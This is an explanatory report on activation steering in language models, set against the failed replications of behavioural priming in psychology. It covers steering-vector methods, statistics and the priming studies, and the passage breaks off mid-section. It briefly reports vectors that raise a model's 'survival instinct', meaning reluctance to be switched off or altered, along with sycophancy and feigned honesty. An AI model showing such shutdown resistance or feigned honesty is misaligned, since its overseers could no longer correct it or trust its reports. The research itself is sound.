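# Judging claims that activating a concept steers a language model's behaviour

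## What a steering claim says and how steering is done

Activation steering is a way of changing what a language model writes by altering the numbers inside it while it runs, without retraining it or changing the prompt. A researcher picks a concept, such as honesty or desperation, finds a pattern in the model's internal state that goes with it, strengthens that pattern during generation, and compares the output with what the unaltered model writes. People often summarize the finding as "activating honesty makes the model more honest", but that sentence can describe several different results, some much easier to obtain than others.

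In research on behavioural priming, psychologists once made a similar claim about people, that subtly activating a concept in someone's mind changes what they later do. Most of the famous results failed when other researchers repeated the experiments under stricter conditions, which is reason enough to ask whether steering results can be reproduced under similarly strict conditions.

### Layers and activations

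Most language models are transformers, which take in text as tokens (words or fragments of words). The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. At each position, a layer computes a result from the lists at that position and earlier ones, then adds it to a running total called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a probability for every possible next token, draws one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The numbers at any intermediate point are called activations. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method discussed here using GPT-2-XL, among other models. GPT-2-XL has 1,600 activations at each position between layers.

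A list of 1,600 numbers is a point in a space of 1,600 dimensions. Steering depends on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that some directions in this space correspond to concepts people can name. The hypothesis fits some concepts well and others badly. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) attributes much of the failure of steering to behaviours that no single direction captures well.

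### From contrastive pairs to a steering vector

Turner and colleagues needed only one contrastive pair, meaning two texts that should differ only in the concept. They ran the model on "Love" and on "Hate", recorded the activations at one layer, and subtracted one set from the other to get a steering vector. When they added this vector while the model continued "I hate you because", the model wrote a declaration of love instead of the insult it would otherwise have written.

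One pair makes for a noisy vector. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used hundreds, and their recipe has become the standard one. Each pair consists of the same two-option question twice over, once with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour appended and once with the other letter. The researchers record the activations at the letter, subtract within each pair and average over all N pairs:

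v = (1/N) × Σ (h⁺ − h⁻)

Here h⁺ and h⁻ are the activations for the two versions of a question. During generation they add the vector to the residual stream at the chosen layer, at every position after the user's prompt:

h ← h + αv

The number α is the steering strength, also known as the coefficient or dose. A negative α pushes the other way.

Without steering, Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta, gave the answer showing a "survival instinct" (a reluctance to be switched off or altered) an average probability of 0.35. Adding the survival-instinct vector raised this to 0.63, and subtracting it lowered it to 0.28. On the same kind of test, the sycophancy vector should have raised the score, but the score fell from 0.63 to 0.60. These results are averages over 50 questions, and Tan, Chanin and colleagues showed in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024)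 that averages can hide inputs that move the wrong way. Panickssery and colleagues also compared layers on the test questions, which tends to overstate how well the best layer performs.

Human readers and GPT-4, which served as the judge model (a language model that scores another model's output), rated the open-ended answers as worse at larger multipliers. Evaluations therefore need to report coherence, whether the steered model still writes sensible text on the task, alongside any change in behaviour. The relative strength of a multiplier such as α = 2 also varies, because the size of the residual stream changes with depth and differs between architectures. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) therefore recommends expressing the push as a fraction of the stream's typical size at that layer.

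The recipe's weak point is its requirement that the positive and negative texts differ only in the concept. They often also differ in length, syntax, shared vocabulary or answer format, and *AutoLexSteer* (2026) warns that the vector may then encode those differences.

### A worked example in three dimensions

Take an imaginary model whose residual stream holds three numbers. The first tracks honesty, the second tracks the topic, the third tracks how long the reply will be. (Real activations come without such labels, which is most of the difficulty.) Two contrastive pairs give these activations:

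| | Honest text | Dishonest text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | (3, 2, 4) | (1, 1, 3) | (2, 1, 1) |
| Pair 2 | (2, 4, 2) | (0, 5, 1) | (2, −1, 1) |

The average difference is v = (2, 0, 1). Topic has cancelled out because it varied haphazardly between the pairs, but length remains because the honest text was longer in both. Adding more pairs with the same flaw would not remove the length difference.

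Now the researcher gives the model a new question, and it reaches the state h = (0.5, 3, 1). With α = 1.5 the researcher adds (3, 0, 1.5) and gets (3.5, 3, 2.5). Suppose the later layers choose between a true and a false answer, using the first number minus the second as the log-odds of the true one. Steering raises the log-odds from −2.5, a probability of about 8 per cent, to 0.5, or 62 per cent. It also makes replies longer, and a judge model that favours long answers would count some of that added length as honesty. The added vector has a length of 3.35, slightly more than the original state's 3.20.

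### Features from a sparse autoencoder

Researchers can also start without a concept in mind. They can train a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a very large set. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. The largest had about 34 million features, and in all three fewer than 300 were active on an average token. Researchers name a feature after training, by looking at the texts that activate it most.

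To steer, the researcher clamps one feature to a fixed value. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, spell out the steps: encode the activations into features, note the part that the autoencoder fails to rebuild, overwrite the chosen feature with the value α, decode, and put the missing part back. Written out, everything but the chosen feature cancels, and what remains is

h ← h + (α − z)d

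where z is the feature's own activation at that moment and d its direction. Clamping is therefore the same kind of addition as before, except that the dose adjusts itself to what is already there. When Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

This route avoids badly matched pairs, but a label that fits the texts that activate a feature may not fit what the feature does when someone turns it up. Templeton and colleagues tested the two separately. They showed what one feature responds to by finding that it fired on bugs in Python, C and Scheme but ignored a typing error in English prose. The first evidence of what it causes came when they clamped it high on correct code and the model produced an error message for a bug that did not exist.

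### Readable, wording, conduct

"The model has an honesty direction" can mean that the concept is readable, so that whether a text is honest can be determined from the model's activations. Researchers test this with a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations. It can also mean that adding the direction changes the model's wording, so that it talks about honesty, adopts a frank tone or describes itself as truthful. Or it can mean that adding the direction changes the model's conduct, so that it tells fewer lies when a lie would serve it. A language model only produces text, so the distinction between wording and conduct has to depend on how the outcome is measured. This report counts an outcome as conduct if the model could score high on it without mentioning the concept.

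Turner and colleagues' wedding vector is a clear example of changed wording. At the best layer, more than 90 per cent of continuations contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2 per cent without the vector. Nobody would infer from this that the model had become keener on marriage. Readers are far more likely to make the same kind of inference when the concept is "honesty" or "altruism", although it is no better supported.

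Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, tried all three on one concept. People tend to gamble more after a paper loss and less after a settled one. Walsh and Barkett built a vector from 756 pairs of prompts that contrasted open with settled outcomes, using Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. The vector also separated the two kinds of prompt in a fresh set written by a different model, so the distinction was readable. They then asked the model, while steering it with the vector, for a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs. The median change was zero at every strength. The mean rose by 7 to 15 francs when they steered towards "settled" and by 12 when they steered the opposite way, whereas a vector that controlled the wager should move it in opposite directions. When the model labelled each scenario instead, the share labelled "realized" did follow the vector,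 rising from 14 per cent to 20 per cent in one direction and falling to 12 per cent in the other. The labelling test used a slightly different vector and some garbled prompts, and Walsh and Barkett treat it as a diagnostic only. The wager test is also flawed, because only about 480 of the 648 prompts yielded usable answers both with and without steering. Still, it is hard to read these numbers as a hidden effect on risk-taking.

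The gap also appears in a medical question-answering task, where *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.002 between a probe's confidence on an example and how much steering changed the answer. One mathematical reason to expect this is that the best linear probe discounts noisy coordinates, whereas the standard steering vector is the plain difference between the averages. The two can therefore point in different directions, as *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) sets out. A probe may also rely on information that later layers never use. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) documents the reverse case, in which vectors steer a model even though a standard method for reading its intermediate states does not recover the answer.

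Multiple-choice tests do not fit neatly into either wording or conduct. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, built a vector from questions in which A always meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected", then reassigned the letters without changing the vector. In all five new arrangements, the vector pushed the model more towards the old letter than towards the old meaning. The confound was deliberate, and meaning had the stronger effect on another dataset, so the result does not settle how steering works in general. But nobody could have distinguished the two effects from a score in the original format. Gao and colleagues also compared test formats using the published Llama 2 vectors. The refusal vector produced a large gain on multiple-choice questions and none in free text, while the sycophancy vector did the opposite.

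A vector's label is a further claim about what the vector controls. Calcagni (2024), in the forum post *control vectors as dispositional traits*, asks how one would know that an honesty vector does not control feigned honesty, and proposes building a second vector from examples of feigning to compare. The comparison would show whether the model's activations distinguish honesty from feigned honesty, but not which of them the original vector produces.

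### Activating a concept by text and by vector

A researcher can also activate a concept by writing about it in the prompt. Which method has the larger effect depends on the behaviour. In Panickssery and colleagues' tests, a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) raised the survival-instinct score from 0.35 to 0.52, the vector alone raised it to 0.63, and both together raised it to 0.78. The prompt had the larger effect on preference for immediate reward, raising the score from 0.49 to 0.81, while the vector raised it to 0.66. On AxBench, a benchmark that scores steered text for fluency, following instructions and including the concept, Jørgensen and Hansen found that prompting still scored higher than steering with sparse autoencoder features, even after they improved how they chose the features.

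Prompting and steering with a vector also support different conclusions. A prompted model may simply be complying with a request. A vector removes the request but may put the model into a state that no text would produce. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved that, under mild assumptions, there is almost surely no prompt that yields the steered activations. Possible prompts correspond to a countable set of points in a continuous space, so a shifted point almost never lands on another one. Even a vector designed to hit one exactly misses at the next token. Mishra and colleagues compare steering to moving a muscle by external stimulation. The theorem concerns only exact equality, though, and a prompt might come close enough to give the same behaviour. Still, a steered model's behaviour is not enough to establish that some prompt would produce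 it.

### Statistical terms

An effect size measures how big a difference is. Suppose a model lies in 20 of 100 conversations without steering and in 12 of 100 with an honesty vector. The effect is a drop of 8 percentage points, or a relative reduction of 40 per cent. For scores on a scale, the usual measure is d, the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation, which is the typical spread of individual scores. If a judge model's average honesty rating rises from 6 to 7 and the standard deviation is 2, then d = 0.5.

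A 95 per cent confidence interval is a range computed by a method that captures the true value in 95 of 100 repetitions of a study. For the 8-point difference above, the interval runs from roughly −2 to 18, so the data are consistent with a large benefit and also with a slight harm. Power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. With 100 conversations per condition and a true difference of 8 points, power is about one in three. Reaching the usual 80 per cent requires around 330 conversations per condition.

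Preregistration means depositing a timestamped plan of hypotheses, design and analysis before the data exist, so that nobody can fit the plan to the results. To claim that a vector has no important effect, a researcher needs an equivalence test, which checks whether the effect is smaller than a margin chosen in advance. With a margin of 5 percentage points, the study of 100 conversations could show neither an effect nor its absence. If 2,000 conversations per condition gave lying rates of 20 and 19 per cent, the conventional 90 per cent interval for the difference would run from about −1 to 3 points. That is inside the margin, so the researcher could report that the vector makes no important difference.

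## How behavioural priming in psychology rose and failed

Few of the experiments that made behavioural priming famous were large enough to detect an effect of realistic size, and almost none were preregistered. The idea came from sounder work. In the 1970s psychologists showed that people recognize the word "doctor" faster after reading "nurse" than after reading an unrelated word. This is called semantic priming, and the usual explanation is that activating one concept in memory partly activates related ones. Srull and Wyer then studied whether priming also affects judgements. *Publication bias and low power in field studies on goal priming* describes how they had people unscramble sentences about hostile acts and then rate a man called Donald, who behaved ambiguously in a short story. These people rated Donald as more hostile than did people who had unscrambled neutral sentences.

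Bargh, Chen and Burrows (1996), in *Automaticity of Social Behavior*, extended priming research from judgement to action. They began with William James's idea that merely thinking of a movement awakens a tendency to make it, and argued that people use the same mental representations to perceive a kind of behaviour and to produce it. If so, activating the concept of rudeness should make someone ruder without their deciding to be. In their first experiment, students who had worked with words about rudeness interrupted the experimenter sooner and more often than students who had worked with words about politeness. The second experiment, on old age, became the famous one. Dijksterhuis and Bargh (2001), in *The Perception-Behavior Expressway*, later applied the theory to everyday life and wrote that people walk more slowly around the elderly and get speeding fines after watching Formula One.

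### Elderly priming

The students in the second experiment unscrambled sentences. Half of them got sentences containing words associated with old age, such as "wrinkle", "bingo" and "Florida". A confederate then timed the students with a stopwatch as they left down a hallway. Those who had seen these words took about a second longer, according to Science News' *The Hot and Cold of Priming*.

In *Elderly Priming*, a post on his blog Replication Index, the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack puts the effect in Bargh and his colleagues' first experiment at d = 1.04, equivalent to nearly 16 points on an IQ scale. Bargh and his colleagues repeated the procedure and got d = 0.79. Each experiment had only 30 participants, 15 to a group, so the 95 per cent confidence interval around the first estimate runs from roughly 0.3 to 1.8, and the true effect could have been modest or enormous. Readers at the time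 mostly saw two significant results from the same procedure, which was more than most papers in the field offered.

Dijksterhuis and colleagues ran the same comparison twice in 1998. The students who had read old-age words walked only slightly more slowly than the rest, and neither difference was significant (d = 0.25 and 0.29). Some participants had also made judgements about a particular old person, Princess Juliana, the Dutch Queen Mother, and they walked faster than everyone else. That difference was significant in both studies and became the paper's main finding. The researchers noted that the usual slowing had mostly disappeared, called this "somewhat surprising", and suggested that a judgement task between the words and the walk had eliminated it.

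Replication Index traces the same pattern through the next decade. Hull and colleagues (2002) found effects of d = 0.57 and 0.54, which were not significant in their small samples, and reported that priming works in highly self-conscious people. Cesario and colleagues (2006) found d = 0.23 for old-age words against neutral ones, but words about youth made people faster, which gave them a result to publish. Jeffries and Fazio (2008) found no overall effect (d = −0.05) and reported an interaction with the rule for stopping an anagram task. Only Wyer (2011) produced a clear success, with d = 0.70 for walking speed.

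Researchers published each of the weak results as the discovery of a moderator, a condition that makes an effect larger, smaller or reversed. This was easy to do because a significant interaction is publishable whether or not the main effect replicates. Bargh later cited several of these results in support of his own finding. The number of papers that appeared to confirm the effect grew, but in most of them the basic difference between old-age words and neutral words was much smaller than Bargh had reported.

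### The replication of 2012

Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral Priming*, repeated Bargh's experiment with 120 students in Brussels, twice as many as in his two runs together. They replaced the stopwatch with infrared beams hidden in the hallway and put the questionnaires in sealed envelopes, so the experimenters did not know who had received the old-age words. Students who had read those words walked the distance in 6.27 seconds and the others in 6.39, a trivial difference in the wrong direction. The confidence interval for d, calculated from the raw means, runs from about −0.4 to 0.3. This rules out effects near Bargh's estimates, but not one as small as Dijksterhuis had found.

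Their second experiment tested whether an experimenter's expectations could produce the effect. Ten student experimenters each tested five people. The researchers used an hour's briefing to persuade half of the experimenters that the old-age words would slow people down and the other half that the words would speed them up. Each experimenter's first participant was a confederate who behaved as that experimenter had been led to expect. This time the experimenters knew who had received the prime, and they timed the walk with a stopwatch as well as the infrared beams.

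| Experimenters expected | Timed by | Old-age words | Neutral words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower walking | Infrared | 6.95 s | 6.52 s |
| Slower walking | Stopwatch | 7.25 s | 6.73 s |
| Faster walking | Infrared | 6.07 s | 6.01 s |
| Faster walking | Stopwatch | 5.80 s | 6.43 s |

The last two rows show measurement error. People walked at the same speed whichever words they had read, but experimenters who expected the primed participants to walk faster recorded them as more than half a second faster. In the first row, the primed participants really did slow down. Doyen and colleagues concluded that the words had an effect only when the experimenter's behaviour suggested the same response. That conclusion rests on only five experimenters with each expectation. The experiment shows that experimenters' expectations can alter both how participants behave and how that behaviour is recorded, but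 it cannot show what happened in Bargh's laboratory in the 1990s.

Bargh answered in March 2012 with a blog post called "Nothing in Their Heads", which he later took down. He wrote that the original experimenter had not known who was in which group. If so, experimenter expectation is a much weaker explanation for his own result, but this does not explain why Doyen found no effect with infrared timing. He also objected that Doyen had told participants to "go straight down the hall when leaving", which would cancel an automatic effect by making them think about walking. National Geographic's *A failed replication draws a scathing personal attack from a psychology professor* pointed out that those words do not appear in Doyen's paper.

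His other objections were more substantial. Doyen had put an old-age word in all 30 sentences, and Bargh argued that using so many might make people aware of the theme. Some were aware of it, at least when prompted. The primed group was shown pictures of four kinds of people and chose the elderly person more often than chance would predict, although 96 per cent of participants saw no link between the sentences and their walking. The picture question also served as a manipulation check, since it showed that the sentences had activated the concept of old age even though participants' walking speed had not changed. Finally, Bargh suggested that Belgian students might not associate old age with slowness. Doyen's team had chosen their words after surveying 80 people about old age, while Bargh's team had never measured the association in their own students. Axel Cleeremans, one of Doyen's co-authors,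 said that the group ran a further replication to meet Bargh's criticisms, and that it also failed.

FORRT's public register of replications lists two attempts to replicate the 1996 paper under the entry *Automaticity of social behavior*, Doyen's and an unpublished one from 2011 by Pashler and colleagues, and marks both as failed. The entry omits the studies from 1998 to 2008, presumably because they were never described as replications.

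### Kahneman's proposal

The Nobel laureate Daniel Kahneman gave priming a prominent place in his best-seller *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), writing of the results that "disbelief is not an option." A year later he warned Bargh and other priming researchers in an open letter that he saw "a train wreck" coming. According to Scientific American's *What's Next for Psychology's Embattled Field of Social Priming* (2019), he was worried about failed replications, the habit of leaving negative results unpublished, and the fraud of Diederik Stapel, a leading Dutch social psychologist who had invented data for years. Kahneman still called himself a general believer. He proposed that the leading laboratories settle the matter by replicating the main effects together under rigorous conditions.

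Replication Index calculates that the collaboration would have needed only 400 participants in total to have a 98 per cent chance of detecting a true effect of d = 0.40, but it never took place. When a journalist asked Bargh in 2013 why he did not simply run the experiment again, he said he would not ask graduate students worried about jobs to work on a stigmatized topic, and added, "I don't think anyone would believe me."

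To work out what a careful reader could have known in 2012, Schimmack later pooled 15 tests of elderly priming from 8 articles. After correction for publication bias, the average effect was d = 0.42, with a confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.71. The prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new study should fall, ran from −0.10 to 1.03. Doyen's null result was therefore unsurprising, and Bargh had no need to explain it by incompetence. Bargh's own results were harder to explain, because with a true effect of 0.42, a study of 30 people reaches significance about one time in five, and two in a row do so about one time in 25. The correction for bias is unreliable with so few studies, as Schimmack concedes. Including the unpublished failures that researchers described to one another would probably lower the average.

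### Professors and the Ten Commandments

Other researchers carried out the large replications that Kahneman had asked for, mainly through Registered Replication Reports. In these, a journal editor approves a detailed protocol in advance, many laboratories follow it, and the report includes every result.

In 1998 Dijksterhuis and van Knippenberg reported that people who had thought about professors, or about intelligence, did better on a general-knowledge quiz than people who had thought about soccer hooligans or stupidity. In the best-known comparison the gap was 13 percentage points. In *Priming Intelligent Behavior*, Shanks and colleagues (2013) ran nine experiments with 475 participants in total and could not reproduce this professor-priming effect. Lakens, however, analysed the published p-values and concluded that the literature contained real evidence for it.

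Dijksterhuis himself helped to design the decisive test. He and his colleagues first reran the study twice and found a gap of only 2 to 3 points, which seemed to come entirely from the men. O'Donnell, Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Registered Replication Report*, then ran the same procedure in 40 laboratories. Participants spent five minutes writing about themselves as a typical professor or a typical hooligan, then answered 30 quiz questions. In the 23 laboratories that met all the inclusion criteria, with 4,493 participants, the professor group scored 0.14 points higher. The confidence interval, from −0.71 to 1.00, excludes even the smaller effect found in the reruns. Neither men nor women showed a difference. Across all 40 laboratories and 6,454 participants, the gap was −0.02 points.

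One exploratory result in this study offers some support for priming. Almost two thirds of the participants said afterwards that the writing task and the quiz might be connected. Among those who did not suspect any connection or influence, the professor group scored 2.3 points higher, with an interval that excluded zero. When O'Donnell and colleagues looked for the same pattern across all 40 laboratories, the difference shrank to 1.2 points and the interval included zero. The comparison within this subgroup was also no longer randomized, since the task people received could affect whether they became suspicious.

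The closest human precedent for claims about making an agent more virtuous is an experiment on honesty. Mazar, Amir and Ariely (2008) asked students to write down either as many of the Ten Commandments as they could remember or ten books they had read in high school. The students then searched grids of numbers for pairs that add up to ten, with a chance of being paid $10 for each grid solved. Half of them tore out and kept the worksheet, so they could claim any score they liked. Among these students, those who had recalled books claimed 4.22 grids on average, and those who had recalled the Commandments claimed 2.77 (d = 0.48). Students who had to hand in their worksheets solved about three grids whichever list they had written. The reminder seemed to have eliminated cheating, and policy recommendations for President Obama included the study.

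Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018), in *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, repeated the 2008 experiment in 25 laboratories with 5,786 participants. The original authors supplied materials and approved the protocol. The main analysis covered 19 laboratories and 4,674 people, of whom 2,294 were in the two groups that could cheat. In those groups, people who had recalled the Ten Commandments claimed 0.11 more grids than people who had recalled books, with a confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.31. The effect was −0.04 standard deviations, with the minus sign indicating a difference opposite to the original. The confidence interval therefore allows a reduction in claimed scores of at most 0.09 of a grid, compared with the 1.45 reported in 2008. Results varied no more between laboratories than expected by chance, and the effect was not reliably larger where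 participants were more religious.

A weakness of this replication is that there may have been little cheating for a moral reminder to reduce. Among students who recalled books, those who could cheat claimed only 0.15 more grids than those who could not, and the interval for that difference includes zero. Verschuere and colleagues also tried a comparison closer to the original analysis, setting the claims of students who could cheat against the scores that experimenters had verified for those who could not. By that measure, the books group overclaimed by 0.56 grids and the Commandments group by 0.83, which is again the opposite of the predicted direction, although some of the gap between claimed and verified scores may come from people who solved a grid and forgot to circle the numbers. The replication is strong evidence that this procedure does not make students more honest, but weaker evidence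 about what a reminder would do where lying is common.

An explicit promise may reduce dishonesty slightly more than a reminder does. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports seven preregistered studies in which dishonest behaviour fell slightly after people committed in writing to behave honestly. But people who take an oath are told openly what is expected of them, and behavioural priming was interesting because it was supposed to work without that.

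### Money priming

The third famous group of results concerned money. Vohs, Mead and Goode reported in 2006 that subtle reminders of money made people work harder on difficult tasks and be less willing to help others. Doug Rohrer and colleagues later repeated one of these experiments with 180 students. Some unscrambled sentences about money, some sat beside a pile of play money, and a control group did neither. All of them then worked on a spatial puzzle, and the groups did not differ in how long they persisted before asking for a hint.

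Scientific American also describes a 2019 meta-analysis of hundreds of money-priming studies. The analysis found little support for the large effects reported in the early papers, and effects were larger in published studies than in unpublished ones that researchers had shared. Eugene Caruso, who had reported in 2013 that reminders of money increase support for free-market capitalism, ran larger tests and concluded that the effects had no robust support.

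### Three meta-analyses

Researchers who pooled the evidence have reached opposite conclusions, largely because they pooled different sets of studies. Dolores Albarracín co-wrote both favourable reviews, Weingarten and colleagues (2016) and Dai and colleagues (2023). The unfavourable review, *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024), included only close replications, which tried to follow an earlier experiment's method as exactly as possible.

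| Review | What it pooled | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Weingarten and colleagues | 352 results with word primes directly related to the behaviour measured | Small, and present when the prime concerned a goal people cared about |
| Dai and colleagues | 862 effects from 351 studies with many kinds of prime | d = 0.37; about 0.02 in preregistered studies |
| Mac Giolla and colleagues | 70 close replications of 49 findings | d = 0.07; 0.40 with an original author on the team, 0.002 without |

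Weingarten's review left out primes whose link to the behaviour was metaphorical. That excluded the old-age words and the money studies, so its positive average is not evidence for either. Dai's review was much broader. One correction for publication bias lowered its average to 0.29, still clearly above zero, and the team concluded that priming is real and that researchers should move on to studying how it works. But only three of the 224 included reports described a preregistered study, and the 0.02 comes from those three.

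The close replications involved 30,372 people, compared with 3,087 in the original experiments, which had an average effect of d = 0.72. Of the 18 replications whose team included an original author, 12 found a significant effect in the expected direction, but none of the 52 by independent teams did. The average effect in those 52 was 0.002, with a confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.03, and their results varied no more than expected from sampling error.

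This clean split has two possible explanations. Original authors may know things about their procedures that never reached the methods section, or they may have had more freedom in running and analysing the studies. The data favour the second explanation but are not conclusive. Of the 12 successes, 11 were not preregistered, and the successful replications had a median of 60 participants, against 132 for the unsuccessful ones. The replicated findings were also not a random sample. Independent teams tested 35 of them and may have picked the ones they already doubted. Mac Giolla and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that the burden of proof now lies with those who believe in the effect.

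### The defenders' case

Defenders of priming have usually said that a prime's effect depends on a person's existing associations and situation, which differ between countries and decades. Cesario, and separately Stroebe and Strack, argued in 2014 that a failed replication therefore reveals little, since some unknown condition may have been absent. Stroebe added that published papers seldom describe procedures completely, and that copying old materials exactly can weaken a manipulation whose meaning has changed. Baumeister suggested that running such experiments takes flair, which replicators may lack.

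The argument from context has some merit, and it makes a prediction. If hidden conditions switch the effect on and off, results should vary across dozens of laboratories in many countries, because some would meet the conditions by luck. In the Ten Commandments project, results varied no more than chance would explain. In the professor project, they varied modestly more than that across all 40 laboratories, but not among the 23 that met the criteria. A defender can still reply that every laboratory lacked the crucial condition, but someone then has to name that condition and show that the effect returns when it is present. The appeal to skill has fared worse. More than 160 researchers took part in the independent replications that Mac Giolla and colleagues collected. *No relationship between researcher impact and replication effect* analysed a multi-laboratory test of another priming effect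 and found that experienced researchers obtained no larger effects than novices.

Bargh defended priming in 2012 by arguing that no single experiment should decide the matter, because dozens if not hundreds of conceptual replications, which test an idea with altered methods, supported the effect. Matthew Lieberman agreed in a post that it did not matter whether Bargh's exact words slowed people in that exact hallway, because the interesting question was whether activating a concept makes people act it out in general. He also mentioned that his laboratory had failed to replicate the elderly study and had not published the result. Dijksterhuis told a reporter in 2019 that his professor paper "did not pass the test of time" but that he had "no doubts whatsoever that in real life, behaviour priming works".

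In *Priming*, published on Replication Index, Schimmack criticises the statistical form of this defence, the Dai meta-analysis. He argues that averaging studies filtered by selective publication produces a biased average. Corrections for bias help only as far as their assumptions hold, and Dai's team reported no prediction interval, so a reader cannot tell what to expect from a new study. His main complaint is that a positive average over hundreds of different primes and outcomes does not identify a single procedure that would work if a sceptic ran it. He also objects to the double standard of counting positive results without preregistration as evidence while treating preregistered failures as inconclusive.

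Dai's team can fairly answer that three preregistered reports are very few, and that replicators did not choose their targets at random. The 0.02 would prove little alone, but it is consistent with the multi-laboratory studies and the 52 independent replications, while the positive average comes almost entirely from work without those safeguards. On present evidence, the famous effects are either absent or far too small for the original experiments to have detected. It is still an open question whether some subtle cues change some behaviour.

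### What survived

Semantic priming, in which people recognize a word faster after seeing a related one, is well established. Behavioural priming theory starts from the same mechanism, that a prime makes related concepts easier to bring to mind. Doyen's participants picked out the elderly person's picture, which fits that account. Independent replications have failed to support the next step, from an accessible concept to changed behaviour.

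There is no dispute that people can notice visible cues and act on them. According to Replication Index, 84 per cent of the effects in Dai's meta-analysis came from primes that participants could see, and only 38 per cent came from studies that questioned participants step by step about what they had noticed. Part of the positive average effect may therefore come from people who understood a hint and followed it.

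Some researchers now defend a more modest claim, that a prime can nudge people towards a goal they already hold. Esther Papies found that words such as "diet" and "trim figure" on a menu led to healthier choices among people trying to lose weight, but not among others. The neuroscientist Antonia Hamilton, who compares the same people with and without a prime, reports smaller effects on helpful behaviour than the classic studies did. Gary Latham set out to refute Bargh, but says that for ten years he has instead found that words about success raise the earnings of telephone marketers. *Publication bias and low power in field studies on goal priming* criticises the field studies for both of the problems in its title. The goal-priming results are more plausible than the claim that reading the word "Florida" makes people walk more slowly, but they still need large, preregistered and independent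 replications.

### Causes of the failure

The causes below reinforced one another, and how far they carry over to language models is a separate question.

- Small samples. The original studies that Mac Giolla and colleagues examined had 63 participants on average. If the true effect is d = 0.40, a study of that size finds it about one time in three, and the studies that reach significance tend to overstate it.
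- Selective publication. Journals favoured positive results, and failures like Lieberman's stayed in the laboratory. Conceptual replications may have made matters worse, as *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects* warns: when one of them fails, researchers can blame whatever they changed and never report it.
- Flexible analysis. In 2011 three researchers "showed" that listening to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" makes people younger. They analysed their data in many ways and reported only the version that worked, a practice they described as common in psychology.
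- Unblinded measurement. Doyen's experimenters, stopwatch in hand, recorded an effect that the infrared beams did not. Lunbeck, reviewing Ruth Leys's history of priming research in *Science* in 2025, notes that psychologists had known for decades how participants and experimenters respond to what an experiment seems to call for.
- Tracking the sign and not the size. Dijksterhuis's d of 0.25 pointed the same way as Bargh's 1.04, so it passed for rough agreement, although it was a quarter as large.
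- Moderators invented after the fact. Self-consciousness, a stopping rule and an intervening task each explained one disappointing result. Every such explanation also narrowed a theory whose appeal had been its generality, and researchers seldom went on to test the new condition in a fresh sample.

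## Where the comparison with priming holds and where it breaks

Small samples caused much of the unreliability in priming research, and they are the easiest of its problems for a steering researcher to avoid. Sherman and Rivers (2021), in *There's Nothing Social about Social Priming*, trace them to experimental design. In a between-subjects design, each person sees one kind of prime, so the researcher has to compare different people. In a within-subjects design, each person sees every kind, often over hundreds of trials, so the researcher can compare each person's responses across primes. All 29 priming effects in the relevant chapter of Kahneman's book came from between-subjects experiments. Almost all the priming tasks that replicate well use within-subjects designs.

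Sherman and Rivers took four of those reliable tasks and analysed the data twice, once in full and once with only one trial from each participant. All four effects were significant in the full data, but only one was significant in the reduced data, and only barely. A researcher who wants 80 per cent power to detect that people recognize "doctor" faster after "nurse" needs 17 people in a within-subjects design and 602 in a between-subjects one. Sherman and Rivers do not claim that the famous effects would reappear in larger studies, and they cite several large studies that found no effect.

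Steering experiments are within-subjects almost by default. A researcher can run the same prompt with and without the vector, so differences between prompts don't affect the comparison. Psychologists often avoid this design because the first condition may influence the second, but nothing carries over between a model's runs unless someone puts it in the prompt. Extra runs also cost little.

However, testing a vector on ten thousand prompts can give a precise estimate of its effect on only one model, and its effect on other models remains unknown. Having the model play a hundred different people does not solve this problem, because the personas are closer to a hundred prompts than to a hundred participants. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested "digital twins", language models that receive one person's answers to over 500 questions and then reply as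 that person. Across 19 preregistered studies, the twins' answers scored 0.748 on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect. The same model without any personal information scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629.

### A known push

Bargh and Doyen could disagree about whether 30 old-age words were too many because neither could measure how strongly a word list affects a participant. Steering researchers know exactly which numbers they added to which layer, and another laboratory can add the same numbers to the same model. They can also vary the strength of the intervention. An effect that rises steadily over several strengths is harder to attribute to chance than a single difference between two groups, although side effects such as garbled text also increase with strength.

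The effect of steering depends on how the vector was built as well as on the strength at which it is applied. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) varied the number of examples used to build a vector for a "vegan" persona. Vectors from few examples worked best at low strengths, while vectors from many examples kept improving as the strength rose, until the quality of the text collapsed. Two laboratories that both report a coefficient of 4 may therefore differ considerably in how close they are to the best strength for their vectors.

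### Expectations without an experimenter

Steering experiments don't involve timing people with a stopwatch as they walk down a hallway, so the biased timing that Doyen documented has no direct counterpart. A judge model can still introduce bias. If steered answers mention honesty often, the judge can in effect tell the conditions apart even when the researcher has removed the labels.

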